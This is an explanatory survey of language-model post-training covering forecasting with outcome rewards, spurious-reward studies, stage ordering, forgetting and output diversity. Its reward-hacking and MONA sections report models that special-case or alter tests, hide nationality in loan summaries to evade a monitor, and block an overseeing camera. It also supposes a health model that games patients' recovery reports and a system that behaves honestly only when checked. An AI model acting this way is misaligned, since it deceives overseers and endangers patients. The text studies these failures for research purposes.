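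Training can move on to the next question before settling the current one, because random errors partly cancel out over many updates. But each result carries very little information. If one patient gets each treatment, both have the same result 54% of the time, which doesn't show which treatment is better. The better treatment looks better in 28% of pairs and worse in 18%. By the rough $(2q-1)^2$ rule for noisy labels, it takes about 46 pairs to provide as much information as one correct label.

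A doctor can often give that verdict in a few minutes by following the reasoning. If advice about a child's fever leaves out the signs that need urgent care, the doctor can tell it is bad without counting recoveries. This judgment draws on past trials and on knowledge of how the body works. For a new drug with no such evidence, the doctor has much less to judge by, and the developer may still need the 700 patients.

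### Training on forecasts

Forecasting is the best-studied case of training on noisy outcomes. The model gives a probability $p$ that an event will happen, and $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Most studies use a reward based on the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, for which lower is better. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The first term is zero only when $p=q$, so the model does best by giving the true probability. When an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30.

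In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-weight model with this reward. They used 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and about 100,000 software-generated questions. Each prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions led it to memorise the results.

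On 1,265 later questions, the Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190 when seven forecasts from the trained model were combined. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202 with a single forecast. Combining forecasts usually helps, so this comparison slightly favours the trained model. Another version of the trained model scored 0.192, which wasn't significantly better than o1. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, much better than any of the models.

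Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. It gave 39.3% of its forecasts a probability below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. This seems to happen because standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence or wrote gibberish, so the longer training runs needed extra penalties for both.

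Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out how the division distorts probabilities. In a large group, it makes training aim for

$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k}$$

where $q(k)$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is how much the forecasts' scores vary if $k$ happens. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's forecasts are all close to 10%. Their scores vary about nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. These large differences are rare, but they balance the small differences that occur the rest of the time. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ makes both the same size, so the frequent "no" results dominate and the target becomes about 1%. As the forecasts fall towards 1%, the target falls further. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious.

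*AlphaBet* also trained its model to search for evidence. The model looked for news articles itself and forecast the same event on several dates, so one outcome could be used to score several decisions. To see where the improvement came from, the study had one model forecast from evidence that another had gathered. Training had improved both how well the model gathered evidence and how well it used it.

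*Future-as-Label* trained its model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training on about 10,000 questions that other AI agents had already researched. The table compares the results with forecasts that require no research. Each row uses different questions, so scores can't be compared between rows.

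| Model | Score before training | Score after training | Score without research |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, seven forecasts combined after training | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.250 (always 50%) |
| Qwen3-32B in *Future-as-Label* | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.250 (always 50%) |
| GLM-4.5-Air in *AlphaBet*, several possible outcomes | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 (equal probabilities) |
| gpt-oss-120b in Mantic's post, higher is better | 38.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 (always 18.8%) |

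Qwen3-32B's forecasts were initially barely better than always answering 50%, so part of its large improvement probably came from learning not to be overconfident. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. A smaller gap is useful in itself, since events that a health model rates 90% likely should happen nine times out of ten, but it is different from knowing more about the world.

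Mantic's model finished slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and its forecasts differed from the leading models' forecasts more than most of those differed from one another. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model. When Mantic trained the model without the prepared research, it gained three points instead of seven.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let the model search during training, using 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 new questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better). Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.250. The questions were chosen because bettors were undecided on them, yet the market scored 0.189. Training mostly improved reliability. The model stopped leaving a fifth of the questions unanswered, gave better-calibrated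 probabilities, and searched less. When the models could see the market price, they all moved their forecasts close to it, and none reliably beat it.

On yes-or-no questions, a model with completely wrong reasoning also has a good chance of guessing right, and training then reinforces that reasoning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They generated about 52,000 of them from news articles and trained an 8-billion-weight model to give a name and a probability $q$ that the name was right. An adapted Brier score gives $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one.

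With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right and the model states that probability, its expected reward is only 0.0025, so the model gains almost nothing by guessing. Chandak and colleagues added one point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward to 0.0525 without changing which probability is best to state. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved. A developer who rewards the health model only for calibration could likewise teach it to keep telling patients it doesn't know.

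All these studies avoid waiting for outcomes by training on events that have already happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead describes an environment with a live stream of new questions, in which the reward comes once events resolve. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) avoids the wait by having a larger model score the forecaster's work against a rubric. *FutureWorld* argues that this kind of reward is only indirectly related to whether the forecasts come true.

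### Checking advice after the fact

Some advice can't be evaluated when it is given but is easy to evaluate six months later. The sales forecast in a business plan, for example, may turn out to be wrong. A developer could have a health model attach predictions to its advice, such as "the rash should fade within a week", and score them later. But some questions never get a clear answer. Experts may still disagree years later about whether a research programme rests on the right concepts.

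In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Josh Clymer (2025) suggests a way to train AI systems for work that people can't yet evaluate. Developers would reward the systems for how they handle evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties, using questions the graders have no strong opinions about. They could test the result by withholding all training data from after 2020 and checking whether the systems rediscover major research results and forecast later events better than people do. For medicine, one could withhold recent drug trials and see whether the systems predict their results.

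The test measures something that graders' approval can't, because persuasive writing can't change how a past event turned out. It's hard to run, though, since the answers can leak. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, and that training on the questions without removing the answers made the model worse at forecasting. They also avoided online search engines, because updated articles and even search rankings can reveal what happened later.

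Clymer concedes that a system that only seeks approval could act like a truth-seeker during the tests and stop when nobody can check its work. A good test score is therefore evidence of ability but doesn't settle whether the model will report honestly on questions whose answers can't be checked later. One commenter argues that the system must also be unable to tell original research from problems with known answers, and that restricting its knowledge that much might make it a poor researcher. Another objection is that long tasks are hard to train on without frequent feedback.

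### Gains from random rewards

A rising score doesn't prove that the model learned from the outcomes. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models on mathematics with rewards that carried little or no information about whether an answer was right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when rewards were assigned at random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Other families of models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often didn't show this effect.

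Random rewards shouldn't favour any particular answer. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from training on them to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it reaches the limit, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Training can therefore strengthen the model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. One of Qwen's habits was to write its reasoning as computer code, and its answers tended to be right when it did.

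Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new test that neither could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on MATH-500 but adds that the prompt format probably understated the model's initial accuracy. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions gained very little. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the models' internal workings and argues that faulty rewards activate memorised answers.

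Neither explanation accounts for all the results. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family can benefit too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, which can help or hurt but doesn't replace a real reward. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so the question remains open.

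*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens without the instruction had a sharply different effect. The prompts and rewards could not have taught the model mathematics, so it must already have had the ability, and training made that ability easier to use.

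This is an extreme form of elicitation, so a developer who trains the health model on recoveries and sees its exam results improve can't assume that it learned medicine from the recoveries. Training a second copy with shuffled outcomes would show how much of the improvement depends on the real ones. Exam questions written after the model's release would guard against memorised answers, which is also why forecasting studies use recent events. The developer should also run these tests on more than one family of models.

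### Any means that scores

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Training on expert approval would probably have discouraged that move. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its reward depended on winning, which the rules of Go define exactly. A patient's recovery has no exact definition. If a developer counts patients as recovered when they stop asking for help, the model can raise its score by discouraging them until they give up.

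Some coding models have written programs that recognise the test cases and return the expected outputs, and others have altered the tests. Adding tests or fixing a loophole helps when somebody notices the problem, but training still rewards models for exploiting loopholes that nobody has noticed.

Whether a model exploits a flaw in its reward depends partly on whether it happens to find the flaw. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce an exploit can't learn it. It also notes that Llama 3.1 8B resisted gaming its reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A reward that worked well for one model may therefore fail for a more capable successor. A model is also less likely to cheat when it can earn plenty of reward honestly.

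Forecasting results are harder to game than most outcomes, since a model can't normally change the event it is predicting. A model that advises patients has much more influence over its results, especially when a long conversation ends with the patient reporting how things went.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses cheating that takes more than one step. Suppose the health model first asks about symptoms, then gives advice, and a week later asks whether the patient is better. It could learn to word its first questions so that patients mention fewer symptoms, which makes them look recovered later, even though each message might seem harmless to a doctor.

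Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits the first message with the reward that comes at the end. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. It trains each action $a$ in situation $s$ only on

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. A doctor would judge whether a question was likely to lead to good advice, without seeing how the patient answered the follow-up. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the doctor beforehand.

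Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and then bad programs that passed them. With MONA it earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
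- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the wording, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others. With MONA it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
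- In a simple grid world, a program had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

The second experiment shows why training against a monitor can be risky. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model avoided the penalty but kept using the information. The penalty may have had little effect, though. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still avoided mentioning it, probably because it already tended not to before training.

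MONA requires the overseer to approve actions without using their results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each loan summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from it, the model learned to cheat again by using the summary's tone to influence the copy. Similarly, if a doctor approved each question after seeing the patient's later report, the model would again have an incentive to influence that report. The doctor can still use published trial results for a treatment, because the model's conversation with the patient doesn't affect them.

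The overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. In the grid world, the program could still learn the task when the team added a lot of random error to the approval, as long as it could plan several steps ahead. When it could plan too far ahead, the trick with the camera returned. A developer can therefore choose a point between the two methods, but finding it in a realistic task would be much harder than in a grid.

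A model trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if its overseer doesn't see its value. AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way, and the health model might miss an unfamiliar treatment that works. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test outputs or giving an answer that flatters the patient. Each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

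The experiments are far from practical training. The two language tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task the team told the model to be a bad programmer to leave it room to improve. Farquhar and colleagues think better monitoring is usually enough for current systems, and they recommend MONA for these only when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Some medical advice may already meet that condition, and a developer might accept a less inventive model there if doctors can follow its plans.

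## The order of the stages and what later stages erase

A developer can train on outcomes only if some of the model's attempts succeed. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the developer samples 16 independent attempts. At least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

With $p = 0.001$, 1.6% of groups contain a success. GRPO has nothing to reinforce in the other 98.4%, and the developer has to run about a thousand attempts per success. If training on demonstrations first raises $p$ to 10%, 81% of groups contain a success.

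A model that is right one time in ten is still unreliable, but it can start to learn from rewards. Raising its success rate $p$ to 30% brings the share of groups with at least one success to 99.7%, so further demonstrations can hardly increase that share. They may also do harm, because a model that copies its demonstrations too closely stops trying other approaches.

### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

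A strong pretrained model may not need demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model of 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, on outcomes alone. It rewarded the model for a correct final result or a program that passed the tests, and for keeping its reasoning in the required format.

Before this training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. At that rate, if every problem were equally hard for it, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer. In each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million answers in total, and its score rose to 77.9%.

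R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages and gave the first three results names:

1. Dev1 learned from thousands of demonstrations of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Dev2 continued with outcome rewards and a small reward for keeping to one language.
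3. Dev2 then wrote many candidate answers. DeepSeek kept the best, added examples of other work such as writing, and used SFT on the mixture to produce Dev3. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the mixture at about 800,000 examples.
4. R1 learned from outcome rewards together with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table gives percentages on five tests. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, IF-Eval checks whether answers follow exact instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over reference answers.

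| Model | Latest training | AIME | CNMO | GPQA | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Outcomes only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Initial demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Outcomes | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Filtered answers and other examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Outcomes and preferences | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

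Dev1 did worse than R1-Zero at mathematics, but it hadn't yet had outcome training. It is fairer to compare Dev1 with the pretrained model, whose AIME score rose from 15.6% to 59.0% after training on a few thousand demonstrations. Outcome training then added 15 points on AIME but little on IF-Eval, and the score on ArenaHard, another test scored by a judge model, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. The last stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.7 on AIME.

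DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* argues that preference rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. That is plausible, but DeepSeek didn't publish scores for a model trained in the reverse order.

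DeepSeek also argues that demonstrations can limit a model, because people's written solutions often leave out the steps where they check and reconsider their work. R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on CNMO or GPQA, which fits this argument. But CNMO covers a single year's competition, so a few problems could explain much of the gap. R1 also trained on a wider range of tasks and with the reward for keeping to one language, which DeepSeek found slightly reduced performance. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the demonstrations.

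### Why the weaker signal usually comes first

The loss in each stage measures only how well the model fits that stage's signal, so training will overwrite what the model learned earlier whenever that lowers the current loss. If the health model trains on forum replies and then on doctors' answers, it ends up recommending water for burns, but if the order is reversed, it ends up recommending the forum's ice and butter. Developers therefore tend to put the signal they trust most last, as Mallen and Belrose did with weak and expert labels.

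The order of the stages can strongly affect the finished model. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a one-billion-parameter model with DPO and then SFT, and it favoured the SFT objective even when the DPO stage was five times as long.

However, a later stage doesn't overwrite everything. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studied how language models, including versions of the open model Olmo 3 saved after each training stage, choose between risky options. The reasoning and conversational versions already differed after SFT, and neither DPO nor reinforcement learning systematically changed their choices. Presumably, little in the later signals favored different choices. Similarly, a bad habit from the forum can survive the doctors' stage if none of the doctors' questions trigger it. A developer should therefore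 look for the forum's most dangerous mistakes when choosing those questions.

Not every developer uses the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's main versions go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while the open model Apertus 1.5 goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. The rule that the most reliable signal should come last applies to signals that measure the same thing, so DeepSeek and the developers of Apertus can end on preferences without breaking it. An answer key is a more reliable test of whether a proof is right than people's judgment, but it can't measure whether an explanation is clear, and preferences are the better signal for that.

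For the health model, a short final stage on lay ratings might make sound advice easier to understand. It could also teach the model to drop unwelcome warnings, so doctors would need to check the model again afterwards.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Finetuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained a Qwen model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a larger model on moving objects with a simulated robot arm. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, so that they could compare models that had learned the task equally well. They then tested the language models on unrelated skills, such as general knowledge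 and programming.

Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left scores on other tasks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar performance only by losing some of the old abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a large loss on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict the loss from how far the model's answers on the new task had moved:

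$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before finetuning and $\pi$ is the model afterwards. In a small image experiment, a curve based on this KL distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%. A developer can calculate the KL distance during training without testing every old ability.

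An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to move a model less. Suppose the health model answers a question about burns with "run it under cool water" 30% of the time, "hold it under a cool tap" 10% of the time, and "use ice" 60% of the time. The first two are both right. If training removes the wrong answer and leaves the others in proportion, their probabilities become 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of this new model from the old one is

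$$0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.30}+0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.10} \approx 0.92$$

No model that is always right can be closer to the starting point. If every doctor's demonstration happens to mention a tap, SFT moves the model towards giving that answer every time, which would put it at a distance of $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ from the starting point. Both models are always right, but SFT also changes the wording for no medical reason.

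Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. The proof and the burn example both measure distance in the opposite direction from the formula Shenfeld and colleagues use to predict forgetting. In the image experiment, distances measured in the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

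The image experiment also tested whether distance or the training method caused the forgetting. A network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for another even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that would move the network least and used them for SFT. The network then forgot less than with reinforcement learning. Distance therefore matters more than the method, at least when the task is simple enough to calculate the ideal demonstrations.

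Lai and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but attributed this to the way it discourages wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the chemistry questions. When they sampled the model's own answers and trained only on the right ones, it forgot roughly as little as with GRPO. When they trained on fixed demonstrations together with wrong answers from another model, the result resembled SFT. The benefit seems to come from using the model's own answers. Where the health model already gives enough good answers, its developer could finetune it on those that doctors approve.

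*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT with suitable data can compete with reinforcement learning on new kinds of problems. It studies how well training transfers, not what it erases, but it too suggests that SFT's bad reputation is partly due to the choice of demonstrations.

Fernando and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can't prevent a second stage from erasing the first, because the penalty applies to the second stage's questions, which may be quite different from the first's. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' findings, since a smaller shift on the new questions can reduce forgetting without eliminating it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only moderately sized models and can't yet explain why a larger shift on one task harms the others. Developers still need to repeat the earlier stages' tests after every new stage.

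### When demonstrations leave too little to try

A model can keep all its old skills and still be a bad starting point for reinforcement learning. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, study one reason, which is that a limited set of demonstrations may not include everything the demonstrator would do. They say that a model $\pi$ covers a demonstrator $\pi^\beta$ with parameter $\gamma$ if, in every situation $s$ and for every action $a$,

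$$\pi(a\mid s) \ge \gamma\,\pi^\beta(a\mid s)$$

The model may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to find a useful action when $\gamma = 0.1$, and it may never find one when $\gamma = 0$.

Suppose doctors order a blood test for a certain complaint 5% of the time, and only that test leads to the right diagnosis. There is a 60% chance that none of ten demonstrations include the test. If none do, a model that copies the observed frequencies exactly gives the test zero probability, so later rewards can't reinforce it. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that for some problems, with too few demonstrations, exact copying rules out every near-optimal strategy at least half the time.

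They propose that the model should also reflect uncertainty about what the demonstrator might have done. In the simplest case, this means adding one imaginary demonstration of each possible action:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{n_a+1}{n+A}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of demonstrations of action $a$, $n$ the total number in that situation, and $A$ the number of possible actions. With ten demonstrations and four possible actions, the missing blood test gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. Sixteen attempts then include it 69% of the time. If it is still missing after 1,000 demonstrations, its probability falls to 0.1%, so the model experiments mainly where it has seen little.

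Wagenmaker and colleagues built a practical version for robots. In simulation and on real robots, it made later reinforcement learning more effective without making the robots perform worse before that training. They didn't test it on language models, which never give an answer a probability of exactly zero and have learned many alternatives in pretraining. But an answer with a one-in-a-million probability is almost as hard to find as one with zero probability.

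Olmo 3 provides direct evidence on language models because its developers released a copy after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They compared three seven-billion-weight versions. Think learned to reason from about 2.3 million answers by two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's SFT weights and trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. RL-Zero's post-training used only reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

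| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93% |

The number of teachers may have greatly affected output variety. Instruct's outputs were more varied after SFT than Think's, even though Instruct started from Think's weights, which already produced narrow outputs. But Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models, so other differences in the data could also be responsible.

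A loss of diversity can be a good sign, because training removes many different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct programs on short programming problems, just 38% of the loss remained. On an instruction-following test, 83% remained, so the model had mostly lost acceptable answers.

RL-Zero's variety also came with much lower accuracy. Its versions solved 49–61% of school mathematics problems in one attempt, compared with 93% for Think, but all the models solved 94–97% at least once in 16 attempts. The pretrained model could already solve nearly all of the problems, and the Think stages made it do so reliably. Further rewards can still help a narrowed model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that extending reinforcement learning on a larger Think model added at least 4 points on AIME and 20 on a test of following instructions.

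### Choosing when to stop the demonstrations

Stopping SFT when the model's score is highest may give the next stage a poor starting point. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three lengths of SFT on the MATH-500 problems. In the table, entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The last column is the sum of the score for one attempt and the published gap.

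| Length of SFT | Training loss | Entropy | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Long | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

The model trained longest scored best on a single attempt, but the moderately trained model could solve more problems when it had several tries. Reinforcement learning benefits from those extra solutions because it can make the model produce them more often. The choice of which model to start from would matter most on hard problems, where successes are rare.

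Other studies find a similar pattern. *POPE* (2026) reports that SFT before reinforcement learning caused a lasting fall in entropy, and that the resulting model solved fewer hard problems than one trained with the study's own method, which guides the model with part of a solution. In *E3-TIR* (2026), models that learned to use tools through SFT started reinforcement learning well and then stopped improving as their attempts became more alike. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeating a smaller set of examples can raise a model's score after SFT without a matching improvement after reinforcement learning.

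Demonstrations can also widen the range of approaches a model tries. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared a Qwen mathematics model, a version finetuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and another version that had reinforcement learning after such finetuning. On AIME problems, finetuning increased the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning made it more reliable but less varied. The three models came from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. Still, it makes sense that solutions from a much stronger model would add approaches the student rarely tried, while a few hundred similar answers would mostly teach it to repeat them.

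Whether SFT helps the next stage thus seems to depend on how varied the demonstrations are and how long the model trains on them. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) studies the effect of training on several different solutions to the same problem. *SED-SFT* (2026) changes the loss to preserve variety only where several continuations are sensible, because many words in a sentence have just one. For the health model, the developer could ask several doctors to answer the same question independently. After each round of SFT, it would also help to sample 16 answers to each test question and count how often at least one is good.

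### Optimising both objectives together

Fernando and colleagues propose training on demonstrations and comparisons in the same stage, so that neither has the last word. The aim is to minimise

$$\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where $f_{\text{DPO}}$ and $f_{\text{SFT}}$ are the two losses and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets their relative importance.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, with a DPO loss of $(\theta-1)^2$ and an SFT loss of $(\theta+1)^2$. Training on DPO and then SFT ends at $\theta = -1$, where the average of the two losses is 2. The average is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where it is 1. Making both stages longer doesn't help, because the SFT stage always ends at $-1$.

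Fernando and colleagues prove that the real losses can behave in the same way. For some datasets, DPO followed by SFT stays a fixed distance from the best compromise however long each stage lasts. They then analyse a method called ALRIGHT, which chooses at random before each update whether to use a comparison or a demonstration. After $T$ updates, its expected distance from the best compromise is at most proportional to

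$$\frac{\log T}{\sqrt{T}}$$

which goes to zero. A second method, MAXRIGHT, measures which loss is further from its own optimum, after weighting, and works on that one. Both methods avoid most of the cost of calculating the two losses for every update, which Fernando and colleagues call Mix.

They tested the methods on Llama-3 8B, with demonstrations from GPT-4 and a public set of human comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo judged how often the model's answers beat the ones people had preferred in the comparisons. The ranges in the table cover three settings of $\lambda$, or three divisions of the training between the stages.

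| Method | MMLU exam questions | Answers preferred to the reference | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and SFT in sequence | 72.7–73.2% | 57–66% | None |
| Mix | 72.3–73.5% | 82–88% | Up to 58% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7–75.5% | 86–88% | Little |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4–74.2% | 84–87% | Little |

The gain in preferred answers is large, but the judging method may have inflated it. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a version of GPT-4 judged the results, so a model that kept more of GPT-4's style could score well for that reason alone. Some reference answers were also poor, including one that suggested punishing children to teach them cooperation. The gains on MMLU were small and uneven.

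The theory and the most detailed experiments cover DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. Developers use this order when they finetune a finished assistant for a new purpose, but the results are weaker evidence about pipelines that end with training on preferences or outcomes.

A compromise is also the wrong aim if one signal is better. If $\theta = -1$ represents the doctors' view and $\theta = 1$ the forum's, the developer wants training to end at $-1$. If the developer instead mixes 10,000 forum replies with 200 doctors' answers and weights every example equally, the doctors supply 2% of the examples. On the burn question, where 60% of forum members recommend water, a model that fits the mixture recommends it 61% of the time. Giving the doctors' answers more weight would help, but the developer would then have to choose the weight, and repeating so few answers risks the narrowing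 that comes with long SFT.

### Tagging each example with its source

A developer can avoid this averaging by showing the model where each example came from. Every forum reply begins with one marker and every doctor's answer with another, and the model learns

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$$

where $c$ is the source. When a patient asks a question, the developer inserts the doctor's marker. The model can still learn from the forum which symptoms people ask about, without having to give the forum's advice.

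Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a related method that marks text by quality instead of source. During pretraining, an automatic scorer marked each sentence or line of code as good or bad, and they then prompted the trained model with the good marker. On offensive language, this reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model did about as well on two simple language tests as one pretrained the ordinary way.

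They also compared using markers throughout training with introducing them after ordinary pretraining on the first half or the first nine-tenths of the data. On avoiding personal information, where lower scores are better, models scored 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers for the second half and 0.0023 with markers for the last tenth. Learning bad behaviour first and correcting it later was therefore less effective than separating good from bad throughout.

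These models had only 124 million weights, and the scorer that supplied the markers also graded the results, so the experiment could miss faults that the scorer didn't detect. The method didn't remove the unwanted behaviour entirely. When Korbak and colleagues searched for prompts that would trigger it, they kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds. Models trained with markers did better than ordinary ones, but a model that has learned what a bad answer looks like can still produce it. The method also made the model somewhat worse at programming problems.

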